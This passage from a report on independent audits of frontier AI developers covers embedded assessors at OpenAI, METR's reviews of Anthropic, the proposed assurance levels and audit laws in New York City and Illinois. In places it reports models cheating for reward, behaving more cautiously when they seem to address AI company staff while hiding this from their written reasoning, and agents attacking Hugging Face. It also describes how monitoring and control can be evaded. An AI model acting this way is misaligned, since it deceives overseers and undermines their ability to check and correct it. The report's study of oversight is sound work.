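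| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and a rule on what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, plus selected tests and transcripts | Findings on released models only, subject to redactions |
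| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR has good reason to look there, because a model can learn to cheat for its reward and customers never see the training run. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Goodfire's role differs from the others', and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. It is hard to call that work an audit when OpenAI is the main audience for the results.

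OpenAI's terms give Transluce less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved, and they have six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

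The restrictions on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Von Arx argues that employees point out things outsiders have overlooked.

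Apollo can report what it hears in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, perhaps from logs, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and a careful auditor would want a second source anyway. But it works badly when the engineer is the only source, which is when an interview is most valuable.

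Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits in public as essential to the deal. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale doubt this will be enough and say the limits on access could prevent a definite finding.

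In response, OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

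On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

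Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

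Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be true but misleading. The model's limited ability is reassuring now, but it will become less so as models improve. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment and safeguards, and METR found the current evidence weak.

METR also read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

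The reviewers worked under weaker terms than METR's embedded staff now have. They relied on the internal report alone, without access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but readers might not have known about the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

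### More access, less published evidence

METR's next assessment looked in more depth at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

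Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

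The private evidence affected how METR read Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. That statement was not false, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

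A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

A committee of the UK House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping the information from competitors, but it is less clear why no overseer outside the company could read it in confidence. At OpenAI, Transluce's complete findings will at least go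 to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though that committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is at an early stage. There are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A financial auditor can check accounts against known rules, but an AI evaluator has to exercise judgement, which other experts cannot criticise without seeing the evidence behind it.

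### METR's independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

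The October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is soft on Anthropic, since METR criticised the company's case severely even though Anthropic held a veto. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot send its examiners away when it dislikes their findings, while METR works inside these companies by invitation. Any evaluator in that position, even one with no friends at Anthropic, has to consider whether it will be invited back, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they did.

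### GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published their paper on 21 September, before Anthropic announced METR's access and before OpenAI named its four assessors. The paper sets out seven questions that a company and an evaluator should settle in advance. The table compares its recommendations with what happened.

| Question | Recommendation | Practice in 2026 |
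|---|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | OpenAI's assessors focus on alignment and safeguards, each within a fixed scope |
| How to gather information | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Employee-like at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI |
| How long | Continuously | Ongoing at Anthropic; six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
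| When | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | OpenAI invited METR in after the Hugging Face attack |
| On what terms | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreements differ, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| What to publish | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with redaction only of sensitive information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in November |
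| How to escalate concerns | To an accountable senior employee, then the board, and eventually government | Transluce can go directly to the OpenAI board committee |

They also want the company to publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt and how. Without one, an evaluator could report the same weakness every quarter and readers would not know whether anyone had tried to fix it.

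The paper takes seriously companies' objection that evaluators on site could overhear secrets unrelated to their work and later take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

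Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's findings could likewise be used against an AI company. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues worry that it will discourage those now willing to admit them. They suggest that contracts could let a company withdraw before publication, which would make it easier to agree to an assessment. But a company could then withdraw just when the findings were bad, which would defeat much of the assessment's purpose.

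Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may also tell on-site evaluators things in casual conversation that they would not put in a formal document, including worries they have not raised with management. The paper treats this as a risk to the company's secrets, but it is also one way an outsider can learn of a problem. Apollo's agreement leaves less room for such conversations. An OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list can still approach Apollo, but OpenAI will hear about it before any substantive discussion starts.

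## The AI Assurance Levels proposal for frontier audits

When METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, readers had no standard way to tell how much evidence supported the conclusion. Auditors in other fields state a level of assurance, which indicates how confident they are and how much they have taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels for the companies that build the most capable models. Their paper appeared in January 2026, two months before METR tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. Its more than 40 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. These four organizations could all get work from the audits the paper recommends.

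### Why the audit should cover the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more, but they don't think this can be enough. Some of what outsiders need to know is rightly secret, such as details that would help someone get past a safety filter, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret.

The proposal's best example of the dangers of self-assessment is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

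Independent tests of a single model avoid that conflict of interest, but they can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways it can happen:

- **The auditor tests the wrong model.** Companies run many models, including research versions that the public never sees. An audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would not have covered the internal prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face the next month.
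- **The system around the model changes.** The weights may stay the same while the company alters the system prompt, filters or routing, as xAI did with Grok.
- **Safe parts make an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software lets it use tools over many steps.
- **The company protects its product but not its secrets.** A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters on the API.

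An auditor would look at computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company cannot explain what one of its data centres is doing, it may be training a model that the auditor does not know about. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written safety rules.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They would focus on serious harm, which excludes a few invented citations in a book and probably one misread exclusion clause, so the insurer would still have to test its own assistant. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business like the insurer is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it rents.

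### The four levels

| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | How long it takes | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months | These tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
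| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff from several departments | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules this time |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size |
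| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, samples of hardware and surprise inspections | Well-studied cryptography holds, and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous | The company kept an agreed restriction, even if it tried to evade it |

Audits at the lower two levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to reveal fraud. Audits at the upper two are also meant to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

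A level describes the auditor's confidence and is not a grade for the company. An auditor could establish at AAL-4 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers could easily mistake a high level for a good grade, especially if companies advertise it. Financial auditing has a similar "expectations gap", since much of the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

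The description of AAL-1 is also confusing because the paper calls the access black-box, but the auditor would get the model's written reasoning and its scores for each possible word, which count as grey-box under the paper's own definitions. Even AAL-1, the lowest level, would often require more access than an ordinary API account provides.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every company whose models are within a year of the best, and recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

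### One claim at each level

Suppose a provider tells the insurer that its model "was tested before release and has not changed since".

At AAL-1, the auditor could run its own tests on the versions the provider supplied. The audit would end after a few weeks, and the auditor would have to trust the provider that customers get one of those versions. Even an honest provider can be wrong about what its customers are getting, as Anthropic was during the Claude bugs of 2025.

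An AAL-2 auditor would get good evidence for the first half of the claim by repeating some of the provider's tests and comparing the provider's release checklist with records of what people decided. For the second half, the auditor would compare a statistical signature of the tested model with one taken from the public service, much as B3IT compares a model with its past behaviour. Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether such signatures can reveal a new system prompt or filter. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore miss a change like the one that made Grok praise Hitler.

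AAL-3 auditors would monitor the service continuously and see release decisions as the company made them. The insurer could then rely on the whole claim unless the provider had tampered with the monitoring. To counter tampering, AAL-4 adds hardware-signed statements and several independent audit teams. Even at AAL-4, the insurer could not learn from the claim whether anyone had tested the model on water damage.

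### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

An auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 needs to know that the company has not left out anything important. This is hard because small actions can have large effects. For example, an employee could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Compute accounting, which compares a company's total computing power with the work it has declared, could put an upper limit on how much hidden training the company might have done. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its records account for 96% of them. Any hidden training run could then have used at most 288,000 chip-hours. An auditor could therefore rule out a large secret model, but not a small secret change. The unexplained chip-hours would be enough to train the small open model OPEN-1B about eight times on the same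 kind of chip, and altering an existing model can take much less.

Companies' need for secrecy is another obstacle, and arms inspectors have long faced a similar one. Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting auditors, dividing secrets among them, and using the cryptographic tools and secure chips that researchers are developing. A "data diode", for example, is a device that lets information out of a data centre but no commands in. Brundage and colleagues also recommend paying rewards to whistleblowers, which needs no new technology.

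In January 2026, the proposal gave early 2027 and late 2027 as possible dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, if large investments began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, since Ansari estimates that some of the tools it needs will take five to ten years.

The model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August, Transluce reported that leading models behaved differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

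### Who pays the auditor

The energy company Enron is the standard warning about auditors who depend on their clients. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron and could audit work it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors should keep consulting separate from auditing, disclose their financial ties and never let their fee depend on the audit's result.

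Even under these rules, an auditor still has reason to want to be hired again. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. A specialist auditor might never find that many, because so few companies build leading models.

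*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

Brundage and colleagues discuss having audits paid for by insurers, by large customers, from a fund that a regulator runs, or through a levy on the industry. They like the idea of insurers paying, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer mainly needs to know about losses it would have to cover, and some insurers are excluding harm caused by AI from their policies. The paper recommends no single funding model and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to handle both accreditation and funding, because companies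 now choose their own assessors.

Evaluators can depend on more than money, as METR's reliance on invitations shows. Redwood Research is less exposed. In a discussion on the page of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, one of its members writes that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten its existence. Evaluators that do need access can also get better terms. Charnock and colleagues point to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR still removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

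### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics have singled out people at METR for their links to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to join METR.

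METR says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a good reply to the suggestion that his seat influenced the findings, but it does not settle whether the same investigator should examine OpenAI again. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

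Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that others on the team disclose theirs. As a compromise, people who had recently left an AI company could work on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit. Requiring a long gap between jobs would make auditors more clearly independent, but it might leave too few of them.

Friendships formed during an audit may matter as much as earlier ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work on site and go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so an auditor who avoids getting close to staff may learn too little.

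### Too few people, and who controls their tools

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of leading models. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which would take far more specialists than METR or Apollo has.

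The paper proposes an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and specialist ones in fields such as biosecurity. Academics could train as part-time auditors, and large accounting or security firms could work with small AI specialists under one lead auditor. Demand for safety marks eventually produced many competent product-testing laboratories, which is an encouraging precedent, but those laboratories had decades to develop. A sudden legal requirement for AI audits could produce a lot of poor audits.

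In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that training more evaluators would not by itself make them independent. They examined documents from twelve African evaluation projects and from three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. For each, they asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. Evaluators who controlled the test design but not these resources had at most partial independence.

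Kenya's institute, for example, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test of AI agents and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The study relies on published documents, so it cannot show whether Kenya could have run them. The distinction also applies to richer evaluators. Adan and colleagues say free credits give an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR has accepted free use of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

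### Expiring certificates and box-ticking

Audit findings can go out of date before the auditor has finished. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during an evaluation, and replaced them with compressed or weaker ones without notice when servers were overloaded.

Under the AI Assurance Levels proposal, how often auditors check something would depend on how quickly it changes. They might examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review decisions after a major release or incident, and monitor the API's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions changed.

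Nobody has agreed on how big a change should suspend a certificate. Customers would soon ignore suspensions if every routine update caused one. But if only major updates did, the certificate would have stayed valid after the routine traffic change that worsened Claude's misrouting.

Fixed rules also encourage companies to follow them while neglecting their purpose. After the Enron scandal, the US set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect financial auditors. It has repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures so mechanically that they risk missing larger problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. One of its examples is New York City's law on hiring software, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change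 employers' behaviour much.

Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors choose their methods and widen their enquiries when something looks wrong. This freedom makes it easier for a lazy or friendly auditor to do too little, so they also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Governments would approve the nonprofit's standards. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and could test an auditor's work by having another team repeat the audit with the same access. The PCAOB's experience suggests that such a body would be more reliable at finding bad audits than at preventing them.

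Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise asks who will audit the auditors under the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

An oversight body could also reduce the harm from redactions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends giving such a body the full findings, including confidential information, while the public gets a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. If the evaluation covered a business's use of a model, that business would learn how the model performed there, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Under that rule, someone outside Anthropic could have read the evidence that the company removed from METR's November report.

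### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an excellent audit does little good if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access, and three colleagues looked for evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

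Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety policies. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For each one, they looked for a public statement in which the company credited the finding and described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard. They found no such statement for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

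Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of risks counted as having no response, because a fix made quietly, or announced without crediting the evaluator, would not count as a response. Such fixes do happen, and Brundage and colleagues cite problems that British and American government testers found and developers corrected before release. But an outsider cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix, so customers have little public evidence that outside evaluations make the models they rent safer.

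Governments did not do much more. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, and only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to check the fixes.

The assurance levels do not fill this gap, because they measure how well an auditor has established a finding, not what the company does about it. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers and insurers will supply some of the pressure. A government could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or defence unless an accredited auditor had examined it at a stated level. That would not affect a developer that does not sell to governments, so Brundage and colleagues also consider requiring audits by law. But existing laws generally require companies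 to have a safety policy and specify little about its contents, so an auditor could confirm with great confidence that a company had followed weak rules it had written for itself.

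## Audit mandates in New York City, Illinois and California

Brundage and colleagues consider requiring audits by law, which New York City and Illinois have both done. New York City has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias since July 2023, long enough to judge how well the requirement works. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

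### How New York City measures bias

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The legal definition, quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), covers software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law could therefore cover a business that ranks CVs with a rented language model.

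Under New York City's AI hiring law, an employer that uses an AI hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

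The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity, using a figure called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 400 men (30%) and 90 of 500 women (18%) for interviews. The impact ratio for women is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60. None of the three duties sets a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes this figure has complied with Local Law 144. The figure might still help a rejected candidate who sues under discrimination law, so employers have a reason not to publish it.

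The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If the same tool recommends two of ten applicants from a small ethnic group, that group's 20% rate divided by the men's 30% gives a ratio of 0.67. One more recommendation would raise the ratio to 1.00.

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, a tool might score 100 men and 100 women and place 50 of each above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1.00. But if men had the 20 highest scores and the employer interviewed only those 20 candidates, no woman would get an interview.

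New York City's rules require auditors to use historical data from the tool's use, as O'Neil prefers, but in some circumstances an employer can rely on data from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different from its own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A tool could recommend men and women at equal rates while the recruiters who read its recommendations favoured men.

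Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's company, Eticas, built software to automate these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), also reports problems with the law's data requirements and the range of groups it covers. For example, the required tests do not include age or disability. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a broader audit that also examines how the employer governs the tool and what risks it poses.

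### Few audits and little enforcement

Employers published only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to research by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). That is very few for a city the size of New York, but it does not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a published audit may be ignoring its duties, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition.

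In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The review described enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection as "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

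The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are often unaware that an AI tool is screening them, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025). Those who did want to complain might not have got through, because the city's helpline misrouted 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, puts the number of test calls at 12, which is too few for a precise failure rate. It also reports two real complaints in two years, too few to support a system that depends on them.

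The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It plans to train staff, fix how it handles complaints and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. These changes should help with employers it already knows about.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The most serious weakness of New York City's law is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and better enforcement would not fix this. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can conclude that the law does not apply, even though the score will often determine who gets the job.

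Only the employer's internal records would show how much weight it gave the score. Employers don't have to register their tools or explain why they consider themselves exempt, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company had to post one. The comptroller found that the department had the same difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

The law also places its duties on the employer instead of the company that made the tool or the provider of the model inside it. Local Law 144 audits do cover the system in use, since the auditor measures how it treated real applicants. But an employer that rents a model may not know how it has changed since the period covered by the audit data. A replacement model can be biased in a different way, as Facchini found with DeepSeek. Next month's applicants would learn little about the new model from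 an annual audit of the old one's decisions.

### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These numerical thresholds leave much less room for argument about who is covered than New York's test does.

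The computing count includes later training as well as the original run. The threshold is about 25,000 times the computing used to train the small open model OPEN-1B, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token of training text. The insurer and the clinic that rent models would not have to commission audits, and neither would a host that only serves other companies' models.

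Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this duty and related ones, such as publishing a report with each new model.

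Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior panel will review biological-weapons tests before every release. The auditor might compare the dates of the tests, the panel's decision and the release. If the panel approved the model before the tests were finished, the auditor would have to describe the deviation, explain why it happened and recommend any steps to prevent another. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

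The main terms of the audit are as follows.

| Subject | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Must be competent and have worked with experts in frontier-model safety; neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Limits on access | The developer can require on-site review and confidentiality, and restrict copying and note-taking |
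| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcement | Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties |

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must start filing basic details about themselves with the state's emergency management agency. The duty to follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The public may therefore not see an audit report until well into 2028.

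A first penalty cannot exceed 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the money alone may not deter the largest companies. But a developer can also incur a penalty for breaking its own framework, which makes its published promises enforceable. This may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break.

### How far the Illinois audit reaches

An Illinois audit will mainly examine documents and procedures. Auditors' right to "all materials reasonably necessary" might cover the model, but the Act does not explicitly let them query it, inspect its weights or compare it with the model customers receive. An auditor could argue that it needs such access if the framework promises a safeguard that only testing can check.

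The audit also covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of the things the Act lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Grok's antisemitic posts, Claude's faulty answers, GPT-4o's flattery and a clinic assistant's mishandling of one patient's chest pain would almost certainly not qualify.

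The rules address unannounced changes to a model only indirectly. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. Abraham and Bucknall criticise such undefined terms. A developer could choose a threshold that no change to a system prompt would meet, and an auditor could then correctly report that the developer had followed its own rule.

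The Act does cover some activity that customers never see. Developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines would not have made OpenAI notice sooner that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because they run only from when the developer learns the relevant facts.

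State officials may see little more of the audit than the public does. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper finds that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so it apparently expected officials to obtain some. But a developer that redacted its most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, would not automatically have to show that evidence to anyone in government.

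### Audit rules in California and Virginia

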